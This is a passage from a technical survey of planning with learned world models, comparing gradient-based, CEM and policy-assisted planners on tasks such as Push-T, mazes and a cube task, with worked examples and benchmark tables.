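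In the example, the derivative with respect to each action is $-2(3-a_1-a_2-a_3)$. Starting from (0, 0, 0), this is −6 for all three actions. With a step size of 0.1, the first update raises each action to 0.6 and lowers the cost from 9 to 1.44. The second raises each action to 0.84 and lowers the cost to 0.23, which is below the cost of all six random candidates. The two updates take six predictions and two backward passes, while evaluating the random candidates takes 18 predictions.

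The example suits this method well because its cost is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest region. Learned models of real tasks produce much rougher cost landscapes. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) names two main difficulties, local minima and instability from differentiating through the whole chain of predictions. A local minimum is a plan that every small change makes worse, although a very different plan would be better. The instability comes from multiplying together one derivative per step. If every step magnifies a change by 1.5, a 12-step plan magnifies it about 130-fold, and if every step halves it, almost nothing is left. Flat regions are also a problem. While the arm isn't touching the block, a slightly different movement leaves the block where it is, so the gradient doesn't indicate that the arm should approach it.

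Agrawal and colleagues compared gradient-based planning with CEM on Push-T, using DINO-WM's world model. Gradient-based planning succeeded in 76% of trials and CEM in 92%. They also found that gradient descent was much more likely than CEM to settle on plans that looked good only because the model mispredicted their outcomes.

| Method | Predictions per decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | candidates × horizon | good plans are too rare in large action spaces |
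| CEM | candidates × rounds × horizon | narrows too early, averages incompatible plans |
| MPPI | candidates × horizon, for each update | sensitive to temperature, averages incompatible plans |
| Gradient-based | updates × horizon, plus a backward pass for each update | local minima, flat regions, unstable gradients |

### Scoring a plan when the model is uncertain

The formula for $J$ applies to a model that predicts a single next state. PETS has five networks that each predict a distribution, so a plan has many possible outcomes. Calculating the exact average reward over all of them is infeasible, so PETS estimates it by trajectory sampling. It starts the plan with 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At each step, it assigns every particle to one of the five networks and draws the particle's next state from that network's distribution. The plan's score is the total reward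 averaged over the 20 particles.

Chua and colleagues tested two ways of assigning particles to networks. TS1 randomly chooses a network for each particle at every step, while TS∞ keeps each particle on the same network for the whole trial.

The choice between TS1 and TS∞ affects how far the particles spread. Suppose the five networks predict that a certain push moves a block by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 centimetres, and a plan repeats this push ten times. If we ignore each network's own noise, TS∞ produces end positions between 8 and 12 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1.4, because each particle keeps the same network throughout. In TS1, a particle that draws a low estimate at one step may draw a high one at the next, so the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation is only about 0.45. TS∞ better represents uncertainty about physical properties that stay fixed during the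 plan, such as how slippery the table is. It also lets a planner separate the effects of noise from those of missing data over a whole plan.

In PETS, uncertainty affects a plan's score only through the shape of the reward, because no separate penalty is subtracted for it. In the example, the average end position is 10 centimetres under both schemes, so a reward for distance travelled would give both the same score. If the cost were instead the squared distance from a mark at 10 centimetres, the expected cost would be 2.0 under TS∞ and 0.2 under TS1, so a planner using TS∞ would much more strongly favour a push whose effect the networks agree on.

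In Chua and colleagues' experiments, the kind of model mattered more than the method of propagating uncertainty, and the more advanced methods brought only minor improvements. PlaNet uses a simpler method. It samples one trajectory for each candidate action sequence and uses the saved computation to evaluate more candidates.

### The work behind one decision

PlaNet evaluates 1,000 candidates in each of 10 rounds and predicts 12 steps for each, which makes

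$$1{,}000\times10\times12=120{,}000$$

predicted transitions per decision. It discards the result at the next decision and starts again. To reduce the number of decisions, PlaNet repeats each chosen action for two to eight simulator steps, depending on the task. In PETS, the particles multiply the work by 20. With 2,500 candidates, every step of the horizon takes 50,000 predictions.

More recent planners use a similar amount of computation. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) reports 45,000 transitions per plan for CEM with 300 candidates and a five-step horizon, which implies 30 rounds. In LeWorldModel's tests, each step stands for five consecutive motor commands, so a five-step plan covers 25 commands.

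These totals overstate the waiting time, because a graphics processor can evaluate all the candidates in a round at once. But the rounds and the steps within each plan have to run in order, so PlaNet's 120,000 predictions take at least 120 sequential stages on any hardware.

Chua and colleagues consider anything below 20 decisions per second undesirable for a robot, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each decision. Most planners with large vision models are far slower. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), predicts features of video frames and takes 16 seconds per action. In the same tests, planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action with a tenth as many samples in each round. At that speed, picking up an object and putting it down would take over an hour. Agrawal and colleagues report that CEM with DINO-WM took between a few minutes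 and over half an hour to optimize one plan horizon on Push-T, using a single A100 GPU.

LeWorldModel plans in under a second, and Maes and colleagues measured it as up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. DINO-WM would then take less than 48 seconds per plan, far less than Agrawal and colleagues reported, so the two setups must differ considerably and only comparisons within each paper are reliable. Even one second is 20 times the limit for a robot that replans before every command. A robot can avoid most of this delay by executing a whole plan of 25 commands before planning again, but it can't correct the plan in the meantime.

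### Making the search cheaper

Some recent work speeds up planning without a learned policy. LeWorldModel is fast mostly because its latent state is compact. Gao and Xu's Fast-LeWM goes further by predicting the latent state after one, two, three, four and five steps in parallel, directly from the current state and the corresponding actions, so one model call replaces a chain of five. Over their complete test workload on an RTX 4090, prediction time fell from 19.7 to 4.1 seconds, but total planning time fell only from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds because encoding images, scoring candidates and other overhead still took about 12 seconds. Average success over four tasks rose from 81.2% to 85.7% across seven random seeds.

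Agrawal and colleagues made gradient-based planning more reliable by training the world model DINO-WM further on recordings with small changes to the latent states and actions, chosen to maximize the model's error. This smoothed the planning objective and removed many local minima. Gradient-based planning then matched CEM's 92% on Push-T and beat it in a maze, 98% to 92%, in about a tenth of the time. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* instead addresses the long chain of derivatives. It treats the plan's intermediate states as extra variables and optimizes them in parallel.

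The largest speedups come from systems that train a network to propose actions, and by the usual definition these no longer plan without a learned policy:

- *LeWAM* improves its policy's proposals with five gradient steps. On Push-T, further steps took more time without raising success.
- *LeFlow* (2026) trains a generative model to propose 64 paths through LeWorldModel's latent space. It converts them to actions and uses the unchanged world model to pick the best. This takes roughly a tenth of CEM's time, with higher success on every benchmark tested.
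- *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a planner together with a value function. It needs about a thousandth of CEM's simulated trajectories but is only 13 times faster for a single plan, since the GPU was already evaluating CEM's candidates in parallel. With 50 planners sharing the GPU, it is 67 times faster.
- An, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WA-JEPA*, train a network that proposes a plan, predicts its result and revises it three times. It produces plans 11 to 33 times faster than LeWorldModel's search.

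A learned policy can still be slow. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) builds one from a large video model, and a two-armed robot running it pauses for 0.95 seconds to generate two seconds of movement. LeWorldModel's complete search takes no longer than that pause. Network size can affect speed as much as whether the system searches.

### What replanning corrects, and what it cannot

In the example of the point, replanning makes up for a rough model. Suppose the ground is slippery and each action moves the point only 80% as far as the model predicts. The plan (1, 1, 1), executed without replanning, ends at 2.4 instead of 3. If the planner instead replans after every action and divides the remaining distance equally among the next three actions, as gradient descent starting from zeros does, each action covers about 27% of the remaining distance instead of the expected 33%. The point still converges to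 3, but a little more slowly. A single disturbance, such as a backward nudge, adds a few steps. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Q-Learning* (2020) describes this benefit as avoiding overcommitment to the current estimate of the cost.

Starting each search from the previous plan, called a warm start, saves time but ties the new plan to the old one, even when the planner needs to abandon it. PlaNet avoids warm starts for this reason. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) uses them but samples a fraction of its candidates around zero, so the planner can start afresh if a disturbance has made the old plan useless.

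Some model errors persist however many times the planner replans. Suppose the model omits a steady wind that pushes the point back by 0.1 at every step. When the point reaches 2.7, the equal-steps planner chooses (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and predicts that the point will reach exactly 3. It executes the first step, but the wind cancels the movement and the point stays at 2.7. The planner then finds the same plan again, so the point never gets closer to 3.

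*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) found that real planners get stuck in much the same way. The planners used JEPA world models to push blocks toward goal positions, replanning up to 30 times per episode. In 12 of 15 test settings, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block stayed where it was while the model kept predicting progress. With warm-started gradient descent, the arm typically moved out and back, so the next plan started from nearly the same state and came out nearly the same.

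Better search was not enough to fix this. Lee and colleagues tried CEM, which samples new plans every time. The arm no longer idled, but the block still didn't move in 90% to 99% of the failures in three settings. At the stalls they examined in detail, the model rated staying in place too highly, and the planner had not missed a better plan among those they scored. Searching again with the same model does not correct that error.

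One remedy was to record the difference between each prediction and what happened, and add it to later predictions for similar states and actions. In the wind example, the recorded error would be −0.1, so the planner would push harder. With a T-shaped block, this memory raised success from 53% to 69% without changing the model's weights. Starting every search from a random plan raised success to 66%.

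Neither remedy helps if the necessary information never reaches the planner. When Lee and colleagues coloured the block red, the encoder lost much of the information about its angle, and success stayed near 11% with or without the memory. An accurate model may not be enough either. In a maze, the planner minimized the distance to the goal in latent space. The model predicted almost exactly what this distance would be if the agent stayed put, but the planner still stalled because none of the simple moves that brought the agent closer to the goal reduced it. Replanning also can't recover from an irreversible mistake, such as pushing the block off the table.

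## Performance, planning horizon and the case for a value function

PETS and PlaNet attracted attention because they learned from little data. Most earlier methods with a learned dynamics model also learned quickly, but levelled off at lower performance than model-free methods, which train a policy or value function from reward without a dynamics model.

### What PETS and PlaNet achieved

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a seven-joint arm, and running with a two-legged robot called half-cheetah. They compared it with several model-free algorithms, including PPO (proximal policy optimization) and SAC (soft actor-critic). On every task, PETS reached PPO's final performance within 100 trials. On half-cheetah, it matched model-free performance with 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO. PETS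 needed less than 17 minutes of simulated running, at a hundredth of a second per time step. The published curves plot the best reward so far in each run, so they don't show any later drops in performance.

PlaNet did something similar from camera images. Hafner and colleagues compared it with published results for two model-free algorithms, A3C and D4PG, and with CEM planning in the true simulator. The highest possible score is 1,000.

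| Method | Input | Episodes | Cartpole | Reacher | Cheetah | Finger | Cup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | robot's state | 100,000 | 558 | 285 | 214 | 129 | 105 | 311 |
| D4PG | images | 100,000 | 862 | 967 | 524 | 985 | 980 | 968 |
| PlaNet | images | 1,000 | 821 | 832 | 662 | 700 | 930 | 951 |
| CEM with true simulator | simulator's state | 0 | 850 | 964 | 656 | 825 | 993 | 994 |

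PlaNet beat A3C on every task with a hundredth of the episodes. It beat D4PG only on cheetah but came close on three other tasks.

The last row helps separate errors in the model from limits of the planner. Planning in the true simulator involves no prediction error, so any shortfall must come from the search or its 12-step horizon. On cheetah, PlaNet scored 662 and the simulator version 656, so a more accurate model would probably not have helped this planner. On finger, where the robot must keep an object spinning, the simulator version scored 825 and D4PG scored 985. The planner therefore trailed a trained policy by 160 points even with a perfect model, and using PlaNet's learned model lowered its score by another 125.

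PlaNet repeats each action a set number of times that depends on the task, so twelve planned actions cover 96 simulator steps on cartpole but only 24 on finger. Hafner and colleagues suggested learning a value function to estimate the rewards beyond the planning horizon.

### Results of recent planners

Most recent planners are given a goal image to reach instead of a reward to maximize. In the Push-T test by Maes and colleagues, the planner starts from a recorded state and has up to 50 steps to reach the state recorded 25 steps later. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%, averaged over three training runs with the same 50 pairs of starts and goals. The gap between LeWorldModel and DINO-WM amounts to two of those pairs. LeWorldModel did slightly worse than DINO-WM on the task with a robot arm and a cube, and worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM in Two-Room.

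These tests require little foresight from the planner. The recording shows that 25 commands are enough to reach the goal, and the planner's horizon is also 25.

A robot can also succeed at the cube task without moving. The usual criterion checks only whether the cube is within 4 centimetres of its target, and in many trials the cube starts there. *LeWAM* reports that a robot that never moved succeeded in 42.7% of trials, and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports 56% in its own trials. LeWorldModel with CEM succeeded in 74% of the latter trials, so it achieved only 41% of the possible improvement over standing still.

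Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel controlled only simulated robots in their original tests. The main exception is V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans actions for physical robot arms using a frozen video encoder. LeWAM also ran on a physical arm and completed 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method. But LeWAM used its learned policy without any search, so this result doesn't measure how well planning works on real hardware.

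Success drops quickly as goals get farther away. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury et al., 2026) evaluates LeWorldModel in a maze called PointMaze-Medium, where the model reached 50% of goals 50 steps away and 13% of goals 200 steps away. On Push-T, it succeeded in 5% of trials with goals 150 steps away.

### The horizon problem

A planner without a value function does not account for anything after its last planned step, so it can fail when the agent has to accept a worse position now to reach a better one later.

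Suppose a dot stands against a wall, and its target is one metre away on the other side. The only door is three metres up. At each step the dot can try to move one metre up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it in place. The way around takes seven steps: three up, one across and three down. Staying put keeps the dot one metre from the target, while the detour first takes it farther away:

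| Steps along the detour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to target (metres) | 1.41 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A planner that scores only the final position, as LeWorldModel's does, stays put at any horizon up to five steps. At six steps, staying put and taking the detour score the same, and at seven the detour scores better. A planner that adds up the distance at every step needs a longer horizon. The distances along the whole detour total 12.8, while staying put adds 1 per step, so this planner takes the detour only at a horizon of 13 or more. Replanning doesn't help when the horizon is too short, because each new search starts from the same place and gives the same answer.

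A longer horizon is the obvious remedy, but it makes both prediction and search harder. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 centimetre, and existing errors grow by 10% per step. The total error is about 9 centimetres after seven steps, 25 centimetres after 13 and almost a metre after 25. By then the predicted position is too inaccurate to show which side of a thin wall the dot is on.

Good plans also become rarer. Of the $4^7 = 16{,}384$ sequences of seven moves, exactly one reaches the target. If the door were six metres up, the detour would take 13 steps, and one sequence in 67 million would work. The cross-entropy method relies on partial successes to guide its sampling, but here most partial detours score worse than staying put.

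Chua and colleagues saw this trade-off when they varied the horizon on half-cheetah. They describe planning as suffering from bias when the horizon is too short and from variance when it is too long. Models with point predictions did badly at long horizons. PETS did better because its particles spread out over time. Once the particles are far apart, the average reward at a distant step hardly depends on the planned actions, so that step has little influence on the choice of actions. This makes an overlong horizon less harmful, but it doesn't help the planner find distant rewards.

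Planners with a goal image have a further difficulty, because the distance between two latent states may indicate little about the route between them. Sakib and colleagues tested this on recorded data. For situations at various distances from a goal, they took two neighbouring situations, one of which was truly closer to the goal, and measured how often latent distance ranked the two correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

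In PointMaze-Medium, latent distance was right 99% of the time when the goal was one move (a block of five steps) away, but only 59% of the time at six moves. A goal 200 steps away was typically 34 moves away, so latent distance gave LeWorldModel's planner almost no guidance. Only 48% of the planner's decisions brought the agent closer to the goal, and in one example the agent was still 28 moves away after 15 decisions.

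More search helped little. Doubling the horizon left success at 12%, and doubling it while more than tripling the samples raised it to only 28%. The ranking failed in the same way with raw pixels and with several large pretrained encoders, which suggests the cause is the comparison of whole images and not a poorly trained encoder. The loss of performance is not universal, though. In a larger maze with goals 400 steps away, DINO-WM succeeded in 70% of 20 trials from images alone, while LeWorldModel succeeded in 8% of its trials.

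### A learned value at the end of the plan

A value function can summarize everything beyond the horizon in a single number. The planner adds it to the rewards that it predicts:

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}}\;\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r(\hat s_k,a_k)\;+\;\gamma^{H}V(\hat s_{t+H}).$$

In the example with the door, let $V$ be minus the number of steps still needed. $V$ is −7 at the start and −6 one metre up, so even a planner that looks one step ahead moves toward the door.

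TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 plan this way. They learn $V$ by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each state's estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In the example, the cell next to the target first gets a value of −1, then the cell before it gets −2, and so on back through the door. The estimates can spread across several recordings, so no single recording has to show the entire route.

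A value function adds a second learned component, and the planner can't correct its errors. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a 12-step horizon, $\gamma^H$ is 0.89, so an error in $V$ changes a plan's score by almost its full amount. If the value function overvalues one side of the room, a short search will send the dot there.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* measures what a value function adds. Sommer and Schilling trained one on recordings without rewards, treating later frames as goals and learning how many steps it takes to reach them. They then ran CEM with the same world model and 25-command horizon, changing only how it scored the predicted final state. The numbers are success rates, except for the cube results, which are the share of possible improvement over doing nothing.

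| Task and world model | Latent distance | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, 25 steps, LeWorldModel | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Two-Room, 100 steps, LeWorldModel | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| Two-Room, 100 steps, PLDM | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| Cube, 25 steps, LeWorldModel | 40.9% | 54.5% |
| Cube, 100 steps, LeWorldModel | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Reacher, loose tolerance, LeWorldModel | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| Reacher, strict tolerance, LeWorldModel | 80.3% | 63.3% |

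The value function helped most with distant goals, where latent distance is a poor guide. It did not improve PLDM's results at 100 steps in Two-Room, and it worsened results on Reacher. Reacher's goals are close and no walls block the way, so latent distance probably works well there and a learned estimate mostly adds error.

The same paper proves that accurate prediction alone doesn't make latent distance a good measure of progress. Take a perfect model with encoder $E$ and dynamics $h$, and any invertible matrix $A$. The model with encoder $AE(s)$ and dynamics $Ah(A^{-1}z,a)$ is also perfect, because the change of coordinates cancels out. But changing coordinates can reverse which of two goals is nearer. Suppose the latent displacements from the current state to two goals are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first goal is nearer. If $A$ stretches the first axis tenfold, the first displacement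 becomes (10, 0) and the second goal is now nearer.

LeWorldModel's regularizer discourages this trick, since a stretched Gaussian is no longer round, but it doesn't tie distance to the number of steps. No ordinary distance can match the number of steps exactly if actions are hard to reverse, because a distance is the same in both directions. For example, pushing a block off a table takes one step, but getting it back may be impossible.

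A simpler way to learn progress is to count frames. *Progress-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains a network on pairs of frames $i<j$ from the same recording to output $j-i$, the number of steps between them. The network is also trained to give a large output for pairs from different recordings, which is sometimes wrong because two recordings may pass through nearby states. On Push-T, the network's output had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the number of steps between frames, compared with 0.65 for LeWorldModel's latent distance.

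In Two-Room, planning with the learned step count raised success from 97.4% to 100%. On the cube task, success rose by 14.2 percentage points over LeWorldModel, but the planner still minimized ordinary latent distance. The extra training had improved the latent space, so this gain is not evidence that the learned step count works as a planning objective.

LeWorldModel's 97.4% in this Two-Room test is also well above the 84% that Sommer and Schilling measured at 25 steps. The test conditions evidently differ, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

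Progress-JEPA uses no rewards and trains no policy, but its estimated step count, with the sign flipped, serves as a value function. A planner that relies on such an estimate therefore does not meet the strict definition of planning without a learned value function. The recorded step count can be too high, because the recorded agent may not have taken the shortest route.

### Subgoals and landmark graphs

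Another remedy is to divide a long task into short ones. With a subgoal every 25 steps, a task of 200 steps becomes eight searches, each within the range where planners like LeWorldModel often succeed. But each search must be very reliable. If each succeeds 95% of the time and the planner can't recover from a failure, all eight succeed only 66% of the time.

Several systems train a component to supply the subgoals. Sakib and colleagues list HWM, which trains world models at several time scales, and FF-JEPA, which predicts intermediate subgoals. They also list SAGE, which trains a subgoal generator and an action proposer for LeWorldModel, and PILOT, which generates images of subgoals with a video model.

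Their own method, Graph Anchors, needs no further training. It finds landmarks in the recordings that trained the world model:

1. Take every fifth recorded frame as a node in a graph.
2. Link consecutive frames of a recording. Also link frames whose latent states are very close, even if they come from different recordings.
3. Find the shortest path through the graph from the current situation to the goal.
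4. Give the ordinary CEM planner the frame six links ahead as its temporary goal, then repeat from the new situation.

The graph uses latent distance only between neighbouring frames, where it is reliable. The length of the path takes care of the rest.

| Task and distance to goal | LeWorldModel | With Graph Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, 75 steps | 31% | 93% |
| PointMaze-Medium, 200 steps | 13% | 85% |
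| PointMaze-Large, 400 steps | 8% | 87% |
| Reacher, 150 steps | 60% | 68% |
| Push-T, 150 steps | 5% | 30%, or 71% with contact settings |

The planner also scores each plan by its closest approach to the target, to avoid slowing down at each landmark. In tests on PointMaze-Medium, the improvement came from nearby targets, not from this scoring. With the original scoring, switching from the distant goal to nearby targets raised success from 12% to 85%. With the new scoring and the distant goal, success was 9%.

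Push-T is harder because two similar-looking frames may show the block in different places. A path that jumps between recordings may then require the block to move when no recorded push would move it. The contact settings therefore triple the penalty for such jumps and place the target only two links ahead, which raises success from 30% to 71%. In PointMaze-Large the same settings succeed only 13% of the time, so an engineer has to choose settings for each kind of task. On the cube task, success reaches only 39% at 150 steps. In many of the failures with the navigation settings, the arm never touched the cube, and landmarks can't help when the local planner can't find a grasp.

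The shortest-path search starts at the goal and stores a route from every node that can reach it. The lengths of these routes estimate the remaining distance to the goal, as a value function would, but an algorithm computes them without training a network. By Moerland and colleagues' test, this is close to a global solution, at least for one goal at a time. Graph Anchors therefore doesn't need a learned value function, but it still needs some long-range estimate of progress.

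### What a learned policy adds

A policy can also help by proposing plausible actions, so that the search doesn't have to find them by chance. On contact-rich tasks with goals 25 steps away, LeWorldModel, which has no policy, averaged 28.6% success, while LeWAM, which has one, averaged 89.7%. On Transport, in which two robot arms hand over an object, LeWorldModel's search succeeded in 2.8% of trials, no better than the 3.3% for doing nothing, while LeWAM succeeded in 83.3%. Each action in that task has 14 components, and random sampling rarely produces a useful grasp.

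The overall comparison between LeWAM and LeWorldModel doesn't isolate the effect of the policy, because the two systems also differ in their encoder, training and search method. LeWAM's policy also receives the number of steps remaining to the goal, which LeWorldModel's planner does not. Some of the recordings are successful demonstrations of the task, which favour a system that can imitate them.

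Further tests by Fu, Siebert and colleagues come closer to separating the parts:

| System | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, CEM search | 92.4% | 63.8% |
| LeWAM's world model, CEM search, policy removed | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| LeWAM's policy, no search | 85.3% | 100% |
| LeWAM's policy and search | 98.7% | 100% |

On Push-T, the policy and the search each succeed in about 85% of trials alone, and together they succeed almost every time. On the cube task, the policy alone succeeds in every trial. Training the policy and the world model together seems to have improved the model for the cube task, since CEM does much better there with LeWAM's model than with LeWorldModel's. On Push-T, CEM does worse with LeWAM's model than with LeWorldModel's.

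Averaged over these two tasks and two others, LeWAM's policy alone succeeded in 86.7% of trials, and adding search raised this to 91.5%. LeWAM thus achieves most of its performance on these tasks without search at run time. MuZero's policy network also played Atari well without search. But LeWAM's policy still benefits from search on Push-T, where small errors in a push can spoil the result.

The advantage over LeWorldModel remains large at longer distances, with one exception. Each cell gives LeWorldModel's success rate first and LeWAM's second:

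| Task | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 69% / 95% | 12% / 61% | 3% / 44% | 3% / 43% |
| Cube | 100% / 100% | 0% / 88% | 4% / 81% | 4% / 82% |
| Scene (drawer, window, buttons, cube) | 45% / 83% | 31% / 73% | 37% / 65% | 36% / 56% |
| Puzzle (a grid of buttons) | 10% / 74% | 5% / 14% | 4% / 4% | 1% / 3% |

At 100 steps, LeWorldModel averages 10.9% and LeWAM averages 46.2%. On Puzzle, where pressing buttons in the right sequence matters more than precise movement, the policy hardly helps beyond 50 steps. Fu, Siebert and colleagues suggest adding a high-level planner to break longer tasks into subgoals.

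In large mazes, planning toward landmarks can beat a learned policy. Sakib and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the recordings, given a goal image. It reached every goal in Two-Room at 75 steps, but only 51% in PointMaze-Medium at 200 steps and 18% in PointMaze-Large at 400. Graph Anchors reached 85% in PointMaze-Medium and 87% in PointMaze-Large. The learned policies they tested still did worse when given waypoints from the graph, but they trained those policies on a short budget, so longer training might narrow the difference.

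## Generalization to new places and new tasks

The tests so far mostly used places and kinds of goals that the recordings already covered, but the main argument for planning over a world model is that it should also work for new ones. A block slides and turns the same way whether the arm is meant to push it into its outline or away from it, so a model that predicts these movements can be used for tasks nobody had in mind when recording the data.

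To give a planner a new task, a designer replaces the reward in its search and keeps the world model. Training a policy combines the dynamics with one task, or with a family of tasks such as reaching the position shown in a goal image, so there is no separate model to reuse. A goal-reaching policy, for example, has no input for specifying that it should stay away from a position.

The argument holds only if the model predicts well along the paths that the new task requires. Suppose the new reward depends only on the state and changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the state, and the predicted state at step $k$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_k$. The predicted total reward of a plan is then off by at most

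$$L\,(\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}+\dots+\varepsilon_{t+H-1}).$$

The old task doesn't appear in this bound, but the errors $\varepsilon_k$ depend on the recordings. If the recordings show only pushes from the right, the errors may be small for such pushes and large for pushes from the left. The planner may then fail at a task that needs a push from the left, although the physics is the same. The planner also compares many candidates, so the model must not greatly overrate the bad ones.

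### Six methods and 23 datasets

Sobal and colleagues tested this argument by comparing PLDM with five methods that train a policy. They made 23 datasets of recordings without rewards in two simulated navigation environments, and varied the length, quality and number of the recordings. The five methods are:

- **GCBC** imitates the recorded actions, given a goal.
- **GCIQL** uses offline reinforcement learning to estimate how good each action is for reaching a goal, and trains a policy on these estimates.
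- **HIQL** trains two policies, one that proposes subgoals and one that reaches them.
- **CRL** learns which goals are reachable from which states, and trains a policy on the result.
- **HILP** learns a latent space in which the distance between two states equals the number of steps between them, then trains a policy to move in any given direction through that space.

All except HILP are goal-conditioned, meaning the policy receives the current state and a goal. During training, they mostly use later states from the same recording as goals, which lets them learn without rewards.

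In the Two-Room test, a dot has 200 steps to get through a door to a goal in the other room. The picture is 64 pixels wide, and the dot must come within 1.4 pixels of the goal. Each dataset for this test has three million steps. In the good recordings, the dot wanders but tends to keep its direction, and it passes through the door in about 35% of them. In a second dataset, the dot never passes through the door.

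| Method | Good recordings | No recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| PLDM | 79.6% or about 98% | 34.4% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for PLDM with good recordings. The main comparison lists 79.6%, the lowest of the six methods, but two other experiments list 97.4% and 98.0%. One of those experiments repeats the other methods' scores unchanged, so the higher figures probably come from later runs of PLDM. The higher figures would put PLDM second, behind HILP. With any of these figures, planning did not beat the best policy when the data were good. Long recordings that cross the door contain many examples of the trips in the test, so a policy can learn suitable actions directly from them.

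With only a few thousand steps of recordings, PLDM still reached almost 50%, more than any of the policies. The dynamics of Two-Room are very simple, since the dot moves by the commanded amount unless a wall stops it. A policy has to learn a suitable action for every combination of position and goal, which takes more examples than learning these dynamics.

Planning was also slower. A 200-step episode took 16.0 seconds with PLDM and 3.6 seconds with GCIQL. Replanning every 4 steps cut PLDM's time to 4.8 seconds and kept 95% of its original success rate. Replanning every 16 steps cut the time to 2.6 seconds, faster than GCIQL, and kept 90%. Replanning every 32 steps kept only 62%.

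### Stitching recordings together

Stitching means combining parts of different recordings into a route that no single recording contains. Sobal and colleagues tested it by shortening the recordings from 91 steps to as few as 16 while keeping the total amount of data the same. The longest test trips take about 90 steps, so no short recording contains both the start and the goal of such a trip.

The goal-conditioned policies failed when trained on short recordings. Sobal and colleagues suggest that these policies had trained only on nearby goals, so a distant goal was unlike anything in their training. Drawing goals at random from other recordings didn't help. PLDM still did well because it doesn't need recordings of whole trips; it trains on stretches of 16 steps, and the planner chains the predictions together. HILP also did well, since a policy that can move in any direction can keep going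 beyond the length of its recordings.

Recordings of completely random movement had a similar effect. The dot jittered around its starting point, covering about 10 pixels per recording instead of 28, so the goal-conditioned policies again saw only nearby goals. These recordings still show what each action does, which is all PLDM has to learn.

The results also held for a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped corridor. Its state has 29 numbers and each action has eight, so the dynamics are much harder to learn than a dot's. PLDM and HILP reached goals about 200 steps away in every trial, while the other methods failed when the recordings were short. Each method had only ten trials, and the route needed a single turn.

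The dataset without door crossings leaves out a place that the task passes through, so the condition on the argument matters here. Short recordings overlap and together cover the whole route, but this dataset has no recordings of the crossing itself. PLDM has to predict from other parts of the rooms that the dot can continue through the gap, and it succeeded in only 34.4% of trials.

HILP succeeded every time, which Sobal and colleagues attribute to the structure of its latent space. If that space arranges both rooms consistently, a policy that has learned to move toward the right-hand side can presumably continue through the door. So a trained policy can generalize better than a planner when it has learned a suitable way to represent direction and distance.

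Statistical tests support this ranking. When Sobal and colleagues pooled their results across recording lengths, PLDM was significantly better than all four goal-conditioned methods but not HILP. The same was true for different shares of random movement. An earlier abstract listed stitching among the strengths of planning, but in the final version Sobal and colleagues describe planning's stitching as only "comparable to leading model-free methods".

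### Unseen mazes

PLDM's clearest advantage was in new places. Sobal and colleagues generated mazes on a 4×4 grid, in which each cell is open or a wall. The agent sees the maze from above and accelerates a ball through it. The researchers recorded a million steps of random actions in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes and tested each method in 40 others.

When trained and tested on the same maze, all six methods succeeded in at least 97% of trials, so the task is not too hard for a policy. When trained on five mazes and tested on new ones, only PLDM succeeded reliably, in about 99% of trials. The policies also got worse as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes, while PLDM did not.

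The difference makes sense because the dynamics of a maze are local, while the best route depends on the whole layout. Whether the ball can move right depends on whether there is a wall just to its right. An open cell has four neighbours, each open or blocked, so there are at most 16 combinations. Every maze has 8 to 12 open cells, so five mazes contain 40 to 60 examples and can show most of these combinations. But the whole grid has $2^{16}=65{,}536$ possible arrangements of walls, before excluding those with too many walls or unreachable cells. Moving one wall can reverse the best direction at the other end of the maze. A policy has to infer such effects from the picture, while a planner finds them by trying out routes in the model.

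HILP's failure supports this explanation. Sobal and colleagues plotted HILP's latent distances and found that they closely matched the number of steps between two points in the training mazes but were very noisy in new ones. That number depends on the entire layout, so in new mazes HILP's policy followed directions that no longer led to the goal.

PLDM's architecture probably helps too. Its maze model keeps the picture's spatial layout and applies the same small filters everywhere, so what it learns about a wall in one corner carries over to another. A later study, *AdaJEPA*, suggests that the architecture matters. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained a world model that summarizes each picture in a single vector. With 25 training mazes, it reached goals three to five cells away in unseen mazes in 53% of trials with gradient-based planning and 49% with CEM.

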